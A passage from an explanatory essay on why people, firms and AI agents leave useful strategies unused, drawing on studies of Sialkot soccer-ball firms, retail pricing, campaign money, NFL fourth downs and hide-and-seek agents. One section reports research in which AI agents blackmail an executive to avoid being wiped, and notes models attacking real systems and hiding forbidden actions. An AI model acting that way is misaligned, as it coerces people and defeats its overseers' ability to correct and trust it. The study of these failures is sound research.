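Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the payouts that followed their written reasoning. The share of the ten buttons that the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Its frequency bias weakened but did not disappear. Adding a reward for trying each new button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. Training also helped at tic-tac-toe, where the smallest model went from losing nearly every game against a strong search program to drawing.

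The researchers conclude that training narrows the knowing–doing gap. The evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in the largest model but trained the two smaller ones. Better results could also come from better judgment rather than better follow-through. Gemma 2 is far weaker than today's leading models, so the 21% figure is a poor guide to how they behave. But the agent with good notes on trapping a cat showed that the problem still existed in 2026.

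### Measuring how much of its ability a model uses

A low score on a difficult task may mean that a model lacks the ability or that it does not fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Goal-directedness is how far an agent uses its capabilities toward the goal it was given. They measured it as

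goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (achievable score − random score)

where each score is an average over many runs. An agent that does no better than chance gets 0, and an agent that makes full use of its abilities gets 1, even if those abilities are modest.

The difficult part is estimating the achievable score. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing from three to five blocks of unknown height. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by about 10% of the block's height. For a 10 cm block, a single measurement has a typical error of 1 cm, while the average of nine has an error of about a third of that. The researchers estimated what each model could achieve in three steps:

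1. They gave the model the sole task of estimating one block's height and recorded its errors.
2. In a simulation, they added errors of that size to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task.
3. They picked the two blocks that then looked tallest and calculated the true height of the resulting tower.

Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 18 cm, and the model's actual towers average 17.1 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (17.1 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.7.

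In other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model knew the heights and only had to state the best arrangement. In another, it also had to build the towers despite random errors and irrelevant text. A final task combined this with measuring the blocks.

Most of the eight models used less than their full abilities on at least one task, most clearly when they had to gather information, either in the two-block task or in the combined one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and their small shortfalls on those two tasks could be due to chance. Several models used their full abilities when they only had to state an arrangement. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had a different weakness. They built specified towers almost perfectly but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers.

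Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then added, "However, for now, I'll proceed". It then built a poor tower. A transcript can hardly show weak follow-through more clearly, though a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its choice.

Everitt and colleagues checked some other explanations for the decline. Longer inputs did not account for it, and the transcripts showed that the models nearly always had the right general approach. The models may still have been pursuing another aim, because developers may have trained them to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring for that reason is giving up accuracy to finish sooner.

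Gemini 2.0 Flash built better two-block towers when prompted to "really go for it", especially when it had five blocks to choose from. It built worse ones when told that its answer did not matter. Even with encouragement, the model remained far below its estimated potential, so a lack of encouragement explains only part of the shortfall.

The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model also takes too few measurements when measuring is its only task, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The results date from spring 2025 and leave out models trained to reason at length, which kept making up the environment's replies, so they do not show whether today's models have the same weakness.

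A low goal-directedness score can also be a good sign. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles call for limited goal-directedness; for example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. On a test that scored only profit, an agent that refused to commit fraud would lose points just as a lazy agent would.

### When another value rules the strategy out

Thorstad refuses on principle to rob a bank, which is an example of restraint. Making the robbery easier would not change his mind, whereas free delivery of fertilizer changed what many farmers did.

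Thorstad admits that he sometimes bends his scruples, but says he would not abandon them even for a great gain. He seems to fall between someone who gives other people's interests a fixed weight, and so will do harm whenever the gain is large enough to outweigh it, and someone with an absolute rule, who never will. Raising the stakes need not weaken his restraint, because a larger robbery usually does more harm as well as bringing in more money. So to predict what an agent will do, we need to know what the strategy would damage and how much the agent cares about that. This is part of Thorstad's wider case against inferring power-seeking from the usefulness of power.

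An AI system's restraint comes largely from training, and developers cannot train it on every temptation it will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how far such training carries over to situations it didn't cover, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal by acting unethically. In one, the agent reads company emails and learns that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the agent. Blackmailing Kyle might save the agent and the goal it was given.

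Models that chose blackmail often wrote that it was necessary for their goal, even while calling it an ethical gray area. After one kind of training, a model still listed blackmail as its first option and described how the threat could work, but rejected it because it would mean coercing someone to preserve itself. The model's written reasoning fits restraint better than a failure to notice the opportunity.

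### How far trained restraint carries over

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations very similar to those in the test. Misbehavior fell surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%. They then produced new examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values and explained its refusal. Training on these cut the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set cut it to about 1%.

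A much smaller set of very different examples worked just as well. In these, the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, but the AI faces no temptation itself. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, misbehavior rose to 19%, so practice at giving advice was not enough without good answers.

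The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on situations close to the test. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. It had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations close to the test, and the model's blackmail rate was near zero. But Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often in situations far from that training than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Training on situations close to a test can therefore hide a problem without removing it.

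Restraint can also depend on the role a model is playing. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model then relied on what it had learned about fictional AIs from its initial training text. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

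These improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behavior, so it was a mild test of their stability. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its training encouraged this. A harder test would be to reward a model for succeeding by any means and check whether it still showed restraint.

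Two other projects from Anthropic's fellowship program help explain why results vary. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents describing a different set of intended values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values, so what a model learns from examples of good behavior can depend on what it has already learned.

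In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer automated audits, and on larger models. This is evidence that the methods generalize widely, but only for problems that researchers already know how to measure.

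Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Claude and other systems have also misbehaved outside fictional tests, for example by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. His assessment is compatible with the successful experiments, since even Kutasov and colleagues found that some training worked mainly on cases close to the test. But if he is right, it is risky to assume that restraint in a familiar dilemma will hold in an unfamiliar one.

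It is also becoming harder to tell from a model's written reasoning why it left an option unused. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team is therefore working on ways to monitor models' internal activity directly, much as researchers did to find the winning moves that the chess network didn't play.

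## Why firms pass up profitable methods and political influence

In a firm, the person who knows about a better method is often not the one who decides whether to use it, and a third person may have to carry it out. Unlike a farmer buying fertilizer, who handles every step himself, a firm can leave a useful strategy unused because one person doesn't pass it on to the next.

Firms also rely on routines, settled ways of doing a job that outlast the people who introduced them. A routine can continue even when nobody involved acts from habit. A purchasing clerk may fill in a form she thinks is pointless because changing it would take the agreement of four departments. Staff have their own interests too. If a method raises profits but brings a worker only extra trouble, she has a good reason not to mention it, even though the owners lose money. Whether a firm has left a useful strategy unused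 therefore depends on whose goals count, and economists usually judge by the owners' profit.

### Why competition may not force a change

Economists typically argue that competition corrects firms that ignore profitable methods. A firm that passes up a better method has higher costs than its rivals, so it should lose customers until it copies them or closes. This can happen even if nobody in the surviving firms reasoned well. Workers who ignore their employer's pension match don't face this competitive pressure.

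Competition removes inefficient firms only if a rival already uses a better method, can grow, and gains a large enough advantage from that method. Suppose two firms reinvest everything they earn, and one grows by 8% a year while the other, which has a better method, grows by 9%. The better firm needs about 75 years to double in size relative to the other. Competition can fairly quickly remove a firm that wastes a fifth of its revenue, but a firm that wastes a hundredth may survive for generations.

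### Free consulting for Indian textile firms

*Does Management Matter?*, by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, describes an experiment at large textile firms in India. Randomly chosen plants received free management consulting and were compared with plants that did not. The new management practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year by improving quality and efficiency and reducing inventories. Within three years, they had also led the firms to open more plants.

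The researchers chose the plants at random, so the gain can't simply reflect better managers asking for advice. Bloom and colleagues conclude that firms had not adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. In the blog post *Evidence of $100 bills lying on (Indian) sidewalks*, Blattman suggests instead that the owners did not trust anyone outside the family to run a plant. On this account, the consultants helped most by introducing a system for collecting data, which let owners see what their employees were doing and so delegate more to them.

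The two readings imply different remedies, either explaining the practices to owners who have never heard of them or giving owners a way to check on managers they can't trust. The consultants provided both, so the 17% gain does not show how much each contributed. The new plants fit Blattman's reading well, since an owner who can monitor plants from a distance can run more of them. But we would also expect new plants if the firms had just become more profitable.

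Competition had not driven out badly run firms because few competitors could take their customers. Well-run firms could not easily grow. A policy brief from the International Growth Centre (2011) reports that members of the owning family held every senior management post in the sample. The number of adult men in the family therefore limited the size of the firm. The owner of one of the best-managed firms said he could not expand because he had "no sons, no brothers". New firms struggled to raise money, and heavy tariffs kept out foreign cloth.

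Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned nine years after the experiment and report in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) that the original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used many more of them than the comparison plants did. Two of the most common explanations were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. If a practice ended when a manager left, the firm had never made it routine. Some of the practices may also have taken more effort than they were worth, in which case the firms were right to drop them.

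Many practices had spread between plants in the same firm, but few had spread between firms. This pattern supports the idea that information was scarce, because an owner can easily use what he has learned in his other plants, while a rival may never hear of it. It also counts against the standard reply about competition, because even after nine years the better methods had not spread through the firms in the study.

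### Soccer-ball cutters who kept quiet

Researchers rarely know exactly what a firm has heard about a new method, or whether the method would be profitable. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by inventing a method themselves. They worked in Sialkot, a Pakistani city where about 135 firms make 30 million soccer balls a year.

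A standard soccer ball has 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones. Workers called cutters stamp them out of sheets of artificial leather, using a hydraulic press and a hand-held metal die that works like a cookie cutter. Pentagons, unlike hexagons, leave gaps when laid side by side, so even experienced cutters wasted 20% to 24% of each sheet when cutting them.

The economists paid a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement, but the consultant found none. Then one of them noticed a different cutting pattern in a YouTube video of a Chinese factory. He and an architect designed a die that offsets neighboring pentagons by half an edge. The economists later learned that mathematicians had already identified the pattern as the densest known packing of pentagons, and that it appears in Wikipedia's article on pentagons. A few of Sialkot's largest firms may have known of the pattern, but the economists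 found no sign that the others did.

The old die yielded about 250 pentagons per sheet and the new one at least 272, which reduced the material cost of a pentagon by about 6.8%. Pentagons account for a third of the material, and material makes up about 45% of a ball's total cost. The economists cautiously assumed that cutting pentagons would take twice as long with the new die, but cutters' wages are only about 0.45% of total cost, and cutters spend a third of their time on pentagons.

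Saving on material: 6.8% × 1/3 × 45% ≈ 1% of total cost

Extra wages: 100% × 1/3 × 0.45% ≈ 0.15% of total cost

The net saving is just over 0.8% of costs, or about a tenth of a typical firm's profit. The median firm would save $413 a month and recover the cost of a die and the related changes in 43 days.

In May 2012 the economists gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, along with a blueprint and a half-hour demonstration. They expected it to catch on quickly and planned to study how it spread to other firms. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. The other 30 had also seen the die work, so they knew about the option.

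When the economists asked 18 of the firms why they were not using the die, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it. More than 90% of firms in the city paid cutters by the piece. These cutters gained nothing from saving leather, and the new die slowed them down, at least while they were learning to use it. One large firm instead paid its cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus. It had not received a free die, but it bought 32 in the first 15 months.

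Some cutters also misled their employers. At one firm, the owner believed the die produced only two to four extra pentagons per sheet. The cutter privately told the researchers he could get 10 to 12, but when the owner asked, he repeated the lower figure. He then cut 275 pentagons while the owner watched, and the firm adopted the die.

To test whether pay was the obstacle, the economists ran a second experiment with the 31 firms from the original group that were still in business. At 15 firms, they explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered bonuses to one cutter ($150) and one printer ($120), roughly a month's earnings for each. To earn the bonus, the worker had to demonstrate the die competently in front of the owner. The other 16 firms received a reminder of the benefits and an offer of another demonstration. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. Within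 six months, five of those in the bonus group had adopted it and none in the other group had.

These are small numbers, so the economists compared the result with those that the nearly 26 million other ways of dividing the firms would have produced. None would have shown a larger difference. The evidence weakened somewhat over the next six months, when one firm in the comparison group also adopted the die.

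The bonuses seem unlikely to have worked simply by making the change cheaper. Together they cost less than the median firm would save in a month, so an owner who understood the saving had little reason to wait for someone else to pay. A reminder alone also seems insufficient to explain the effect, since the comparison firms received one. The effect of the bonus is harder to separate from that of the explanation that came with it, because only owners in the bonus group heard that their pay system discouraged cutters from using the die.

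In 1994, firms in Sialkot began using an earlier invention, a die that cut two pentagons at once instead of one. It saved no leather but made cutters faster, so workers on piece rates gained from it. All 14 owners who could remember how quickly they adopted it said it took less than six months, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters. General conservatism would not explain why the same trade resisted the newer die after readily accepting this one.

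An owner could have solved the problem by paying cutters a little more. When the economists asked 18 owners why they hadn't, six said workers would then expect extra pay for every future change. Others thought the payment would seem unfair, or hadn't considered it. Piece rates in Sialkot rarely change and are usually round numbers. Ten of 24 firms left the head cutter's rate alone for 13 months while prices rose 8.4%. Cutters felt it was not their place to suggest a new way of paying them. So an owner who rejected the die because of false information was undervaluing it, while one who understood the die but never considered changing the pay scheme had overlooked a second strategy that would have made adopting the die work.

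These firms export almost everything they make, into markets that appear quite competitive. But competition put little pressure on them to adopt the die while almost none of their rivals in the city used it, and a cost advantage of less than 1% is too small to drive anyone out of business quickly. Atkin and colleagues think that similar conflicts between workers and owners may also explain why good information failed to reach managers in the Indian textile firms. One of them, Amit Khandelwal, says in Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics* that workers' interests commonly differ from owners', though the experiment covers only one trade in one city.

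### The same price in rich and poor neighborhoods

A shop manager can discover without advanced mathematics that different neighborhoods will pay different prices. Yet DellaVigna and Gentzkow found in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (2017) that most large American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge almost the same price everywhere. Their main data cover 1,365 products in 9,415 food stores from 64 chains. A chain whose customers earn $10,000 more on average than another chain's has prices about 4.2% higher. Between two stores of the same chain, the same income difference goes with a price difference of less than 0.5%.

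The best price for a store depends on how sharply its sales fall when the price goes up. If a 1% price increase always reduces sales by e%, the most profitable price is

price = cost × e / (e − 1)

where cost is what the store pays to supply one more unit. In a typical chain, e is about 2.22 at stores with relatively insensitive customers and 2.81 at stores with more sensitive ones. The best prices are then 1.82 and 1.55 times cost, so the first kind of store should charge about 17% more than the second. In practice, the difference averages 0.4%. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain could raise its annual profit by $16.1 million, or 1.6% of its revenue, by setting the best price in each store.

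This estimate relies on how sales respond to price from week to week, which can be misleading. For example, shoppers stock up when coffee is cheap, which makes them look more sensitive to price than they are over a year. The researchers also examined 114 stores that changed hands between chains. These stores quickly switched to their new owner's prices, and their customers' long-run response matched the weekly estimates fairly well. This is good evidence that customers are more sensitive to price at some stores than at others, but weaker evidence for the exact figure of $16.1 million.

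Interviews with people in the industry suggested two main explanations for uniform pricing. One is managerial inertia, including conflicts of interest within the firm and managers' failure to adopt profitable policies. The other is concern for the brand, since customers who learn that they pay more than people across town may shop elsewhere. If that risk is serious, charging the same price everywhere makes sense. DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that inertia matters more, but they don't claim to have settled the question. They also consider whether uniform prices help chains limit competition with one another, which would be another reason to keep them.

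Managers may also be unable to tell which stores could charge more. One set of estimates covered 2,000 brands and used the same methods as sophisticated industry analysts. In a large majority of cases, the estimates could not distinguish the price sensitivity of one store's customers from the average for the chain's stores in the same area. A chain that set prices store by store using these estimates would often be responding to noise.

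This is a good reason not to set a separate price for every store, but a weaker reason to charge the same price in a rich suburb and a poor town hundreds of miles away. A chain could group its stores by local income and estimate one price response for each group, which would average out much of the noise. This approach would capture only part of the $16.1 million, and the brand might still suffer. Retail pricing is therefore a less certain example of an unexploited strategy than the soccer-ball die, whose benefits the researchers could count sheet by sheet.

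### Why so little money goes into politics

Governments can make or ruin a company with a tax, a tariff or a contract, so political influence should be among a firm's most valuable assets. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns then cost about $200 million, while government spending and regulation affected hundreds of billions.

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) updated the puzzle with figures from 2000. Candidates, parties and organizations raised about $3 billion in that year's elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion.

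| Industry | Contributions in 2000 | Government money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | $13.2 million | $134 billion in procurement contracts |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies (1999) |
| Crop producers and processors | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports |
| Dairy | $1.3 million | almost $1 billion in price supports |

The last column overstates what contributions could buy, since the government would buy weapons even if defense firms contributed nothing. But the gap is so wide that even a tiny effect on policy could repay the contributions many times over.

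The sugar industry is the most extreme example. In an earlier study, the economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that a $3,000 contribution made a legislator almost certain to vote for the sugar subsidy in 1985. The subsidy survived by 267 votes to 146, and he calculated that it would have lost by 203 to 210 without contributions. Buying the 64 extra votes at $3,000 each would cost $192,000. The subsidy was worth about $1.1 billion a year to the industry, or more than $5 billion over five years, a return of about $26,000 for every dollar.

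Legal limits at the time do not explain why firms gave so little. Companies could not give their own money directly to federal candidates, but they could set up a political action committee (PAC) to collect voluntary donations, mostly from their managers. A PAC could give each candidate up to $10,000 over a two-year election cycle. The average contribution was $1,700, and only 4% of contributions were at or near the limit. Companies could also have nearly doubled what their PACs gave by paying the PACs' running costs. Yet 40% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had no PAC at all. Congress has since changed the rules.

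Firms may also contribute little because a subsidy benefits the whole industry, so each leaves the contributing to others. This is a good reason only if the returns are modest. If $192,000 bought $5 billion, a sugar producer with 1% of the industry would have gained $50 million by paying the entire sum itself. Either firms were missing a very profitable opportunity, or the contributions did much less than the calculation suggests.

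### How much contributions buy

Ansolabehere and colleagues favor the second answer. They reviewed nearly 40 articles on whether contributions affect how members of Congress vote. In three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. Even a positive correlation can be misleading, because donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. A legislator from a sugar-growing district would probably vote for the subsidy without any contribution.

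To deal with this problem, they analyzed the voting scores that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, gave members of the House of Representatives between 1978 and 1994. A member who always voted the Chamber's way scored 100. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points, while electing someone from the other party changed the score by more than 30. When they compared each member only with the same member in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences in conviction, the effect of contributions disappeared.

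This is strong evidence against the idea that a few thousand dollars can reliably buy a vote. It can't show that contributions are worthless, because the stakes are so high that even a very small effect would make them worthwhile. If a firm gives $10,000 to protect a benefit worth $100 million, it breaks even if the money improves its chances by one hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little for any study of voting records to detect. Almost all of this research concerns recorded votes, while a firm may care more about a sentence in a bill or a regulation that never comes to a vote.

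Ansolabehere and colleagues add that most firms give nothing, and take this as a sign that these firms see little return in giving. That is a reasonable inference, but the firms may be wrong about the return. Most ball makers in Sialkot also ignored the new die, though they would have profited from it.

If contributions buy so little, the $3 billion that donors gave needs another explanation. Most of it came from about 21 million individuals, who gave an average of $115 each and can hardly have expected to profit personally. Ansolabehere and colleagues compare this to giving to charity. Top executives at 12 large corporations gave about 0.05% of their pay to politics, close to the 0.04% of national income that the whole country spent on campaigns. In another sample, 15 large corporations gave $1.6 billion to charity and $16 million to campaigns. Campaign spending has grown enormously since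 1912, but not as a share of national income.

Corporate PACs behave more like investors, favoring committee chairs, party leaders and candidates who are likely to win. So at least some firms treat access to powerful people as worth paying for, even if they do not pay much.

### When staying out of politics is a mistake

Firms can also seek influence by lobbying, but this may require a large initial investment, because they have to hire specialists, learn how the relevant committees work and get to know their members. Suppose this costs $500,000, and that lobbying then costs $200,000 a year and brings in $300,000 a year. A firm that has already invested should continue, since it gains $100,000 a year. A firm that hasn't would need at least five years to recover its money, and may be right to stay out. Two otherwise identical firms could therefore make opposite choices year after year without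 either being mistaken or acting from habit.

A firm that stays out of politics may have any of several reasons, and only some of them make influence an unexploited strategy.

| Why the firm stays out | Would influence advance the firm's goals? |
|---|---|
| Contributions or lobbying would change too little | No, it is a poor investment |
| The cost of getting started exceeds the likely gain | No, though it may be worthwhile for a larger firm |
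| Most of the benefit would go to competitors | No for a single firm, but possibly yes for the industry acting together |
| The owners think that buying influence is wrong | No, this is restraint |
| Managers have never considered it or underestimate what it would bring | Yes |
| The staff who would do the work gain nothing from it | Yes, if better incentives would cost less than the gain |

For campaign contributions, the evidence points mainly to the first row. The extreme returns in the sugar example depend on an estimate of votes bought that most other research does not support. Nobody has shown that firms would be better off if they started contributing, as the soccer-ball experiment showed for firms that started using the die.

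A company without a PAC may also seek influence in other ways, such as through a trade association or its executives' personal donations. The executives in the sample gave an average of $3,000 to their company's PAC and another $4,500 to candidates, parties and other committees. Counting PACs therefore gives a poor estimate of how many firms want political power.

A sudden change in the law could help separate the remaining explanations. If a new rule threatens many firms and only those that already lobby on other subjects lobby on it, start-up costs are a likely reason the others don't. If the others join in as soon as someone tells them what is at stake and how to respond, they had probably overlooked the option. If a firm still declines after a trade association offers to do all the work for free, its owners may not want to influence politics that way.

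## What brings an ignored strategy into use

A new law can push a firm into politics, much as a strike pushed London commuters onto new routes, because the old way no longer works. Blocking the usual option is the best-tested way to bring an ignored strategy into use. It worked for some of the commuters and for the chess experts who had missed the shorter checkmate. In both cases, outsiders imposed the block, so the people who changed were not simply those who had already decided to. But a block only makes people look for another option, and they may not find a better one.

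Agents can also start using an ignored strategy when feedback becomes fast and clear, when they make far more attempts, when rivals take advantage of their failure to use it, or when one agent finds it and others copy it. American football shows how long this can take when the usual option remains available.

### The fourth-down decision

A football team gets four plays, called downs, to advance the ball 10 yards. If it succeeds, it gets four more. On fourth down, the coach can "go for it" by running another ordinary play, but if the play falls short, the opponent takes over where the play ended. The coach can instead punt, kicking the ball away so that the opponent starts farther back. Near the opponent's goal line, the coach can also try a field goal, a kick worth three points. A touchdown is usually worth seven.

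Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used more than 700 National Football League (NFL) games from 1998 to 2000 to estimate what each position on the field is worth, counting the points that both teams go on to score. One example is a team on fourth down, two yards from the goal line. After any score the opponent receives the ball, which costs the scoring team about 0.6 points on average, so a field goal is worth 2.4 points and a touchdown 6.4. If the team tries for a touchdown and fails, the opponent starts two yards from its own goal line, a position so bad that it is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. A touchdown attempt succeeds about 45% of the time.

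Going for it: 0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5 ≈ 3.7 points

Kicking: 2.4 points

On these figures, the team should go for it if its chance of a touchdown is above 18%. Romer estimates that going for it would raise the team's chance of winning the game by about 3 percentage points. The teams in his sample faced this choice nine times early in games and kicked every time.

Across the whole field, Romer found 1,068 fourth downs in the first quarter on which going for it was better on average. Teams kicked on 959 of them. He estimated that, over a full game, kicking in such situations lowered a team's chance of winning by roughly 2.1 percentage points, which amounts to slightly more than one lost win every three seasons.

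Coaches know things that Romer's averages leave out, such as the weather and which players are tired. But their rare attempts did not go much better than average, as they should have if coaches were using this knowledge to pick the right moments. Ordinary caution doesn't explain the kicks either. A game ends in a win or a loss, so even a coach who hates losing should choose whatever makes a win most likely. Teams also kicked too often when they were behind and needed to take risks.

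Later research suggests that coaches' excess caution on fourth down was somewhat smaller than it first appeared. The records that analysts use round distances to the nearest yard, while a coach can see whether the team needs a yard or an inch. According to *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023), this may have led earlier researchers to overstate how cautious coaches were, though there is still near-universal agreement that they were too cautious. *Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2023) finds that far fewer fourth-down decisions are clear-cut than analysts claim, because models of win probability rely on only a few thousand games, each with a single result. When the decision is close, a coach who kicks may not be passing up a better option.

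### How long the change took

Romer's paper was online by about 2002 and appeared in a leading economics journal in 2006. It had no visible effect at first. The average team went for it on fourth down 15.1 times in the 2001 season and 14.5 times in 2005, according to Michael Lewis's ESPN article *If I Only Had The Nerve*. League totals stayed flat for another decade.

| Season | Fourth-down attempts, whole league |
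|---|---|
| 1994 | 463 |
| 2004 | 456 |
| 2014 | 451 |
| 2024 | 766 |
| 2025, with one week left | 837 |

The figures up to 2024 come from Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* (2025), and the last figure comes from its *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025*. PFF's *Identifying the NFL’s most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* counts attempts differently. It gives an average of 30.75 fourth-down attempts per team for the full 2025 season, up from 16.72 ten years earlier.

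Teams have also become better at these plays, which gives them more reason to try, but most of the increase in attempts seems to come from a change in how teams decide. When teams needed a single yard, the share that went for it rose from 42% in 2014 to 71% in 2024, while their success rate rose only from 65% to 71%.

Counting fourth-down attempts is a crude measure, because kicking is sometimes the right choice. A better measure is how often teams go for it when a model favors doing so. NFL's *Introducing the Next Gen Stats Decision Guide* reports that when the league's model favored going for it by at least 2 percentage points of win probability, teams did so 31% of the time in 2017 and 53% in 2020. The Los Angeles Rams changed later. When another model favored going for it by at least 1 percentage point, they did so less than 30% of the time between 2017 and 2024, the lowest rate in the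 league, and just under 60% of the time in 2025, which ranked only 13th (Los Angeles Rams, *Why Sean McVay has been more aggressive than ever on fourth downs*). So the gap between what the models favor and what teams do has narrowed a great deal but hasn't closed.

### Why a cheap improvement was ignored

The method cost nothing, and anyone could read about it. NFL coaches earned about $3 million a year on average, and more than a fifth of them lost or left their jobs each year, so they had good reason to look for an advantage. One obstacle was that they could hardly have learned from experience that the method worked. Suppose it raises a team's chance of winning a game from 50% to 52.1%. Over n games, luck typically shifts the team's win rate by 0.5/√n. The team would have to play about 2,300 games, or more than 140 seasons, for the improvement to be twice as large as that shift.

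A failed fourth-down attempt, on the other hand, is obvious at once, and everyone knows whom to blame. Bill Cowher, then an NFL head coach, objected to Romer's analysis by saying "that one time it doesn't work could cost your team a football game". Lewis thinks coaches understood the argument but feared for their careers, since a coach who breaks with his peers on such a visible decision insults the people who might hire him next. *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list* gives this some support, finding that college football coaches who were more likely to be fired attempted fewer fourth-down conversions. If Lewis is right, the threat of dismissal helped preserve a mistake it should have corrected. The coach's interests differed from the team's, much as the Sialkot cutters' interests differed from the firm owners'.

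Romer proposed a test of whether coaches were making a mistake or disliked the risk. Better data and analysis would gradually improve their choices if they were choosing badly, but their behavior would not change if they disliked seeing their chances fall during a game. Their behavior did change, which counts against a fixed dislike of risk. It is still consistent with Lewis's explanation, because going for it becomes less dangerous to a coach's career once other coaches do it too.

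In *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that coaches' choices from 2014 to 2022 were consistent with giving bad outcomes extra weight, and that this caution declined over time. Their method assumes that coaches choose correctly given their attitude to risk, so it can't show whether coaches became bolder or corrected an error.

Two of the conditions for change were in place by the late 2010s. Philadelphia won the Super Bowl, the league's championship game, after an aggressive 2017 season, which gave other teams a successful example to copy. Feedback also improved when analysts began posting their models' assessments of individual decisions online, so a coach could be criticized for a timid punt even if his team won. Brill and colleagues later warned that many of these assessments are less certain than they look, but getting a rough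 assessment of every decision is still far more informative than waiting 140 seasons.

Nobody ran an experiment, so the evidence that teams changed is much stronger than the evidence about why. A convenient tool was not enough to persuade them. CBS Sports' *No punt intended* describes a book of color-coded charts that showed coaches when to go for it on fourth down. Its inventor pitched it to NFL and college teams in 2013, and few took him seriously until Troy, a college team, agreed to try it.

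### Hide-and-seek and the pressure of rivals

A football team that punts too often loses only a little to its rivals, especially if they do the same. Competition brings an ignored strategy into use faster when a rival's new strategy makes the old one fail. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps. The agents could move the boxes and ramps and lock them in place. The hiders earned a reward when no seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite reward. Neither side earned a reward for touching the boxes or ramps.

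| Episodes of training | New strategy | What it overcame |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away | |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | Chasing |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | Shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | Ramps |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | Locked ramps |
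| Soon afterward | Hiders lock every box before building | Riding on boxes |

The seekers left the ramps unused for about 100 million episodes. For the first 25 million, the ramps were of little use because the hiders had not yet built shelters to climb into. Once shelters appeared, the seekers took another 75 million episodes to start using the ramps to get in. Rivals can therefore change which strategies are useful, as well as punish an agent for ignoring them.

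The hiders needed only about 10 million episodes to deal with the ramps. They had already learned to move and lock boxes, so they probably did the same to a ramp by chance quite often. Riding a box requires a longer chain of unusual steps, and took about 270 million more episodes to appear. Baker and colleagues had not thought of it, and expected ramp locking to be the last stage.

The strategies appeared in the same order in three separate training runs, so they are unlikely to be a fluke. The researchers also varied the amount of experience that went into each update of the agents. The standard setup took 132 million episodes to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps, and agents trained with the two smallest amounts never reached it. Agents also discovered fewer strategies when the layout varied less from game to game. So competition gave the agents a reason to change, but they also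 needed varied conditions and a great many attempts, and few people or firms will ever get 380 million attempts at a task.

### When agents share what they find

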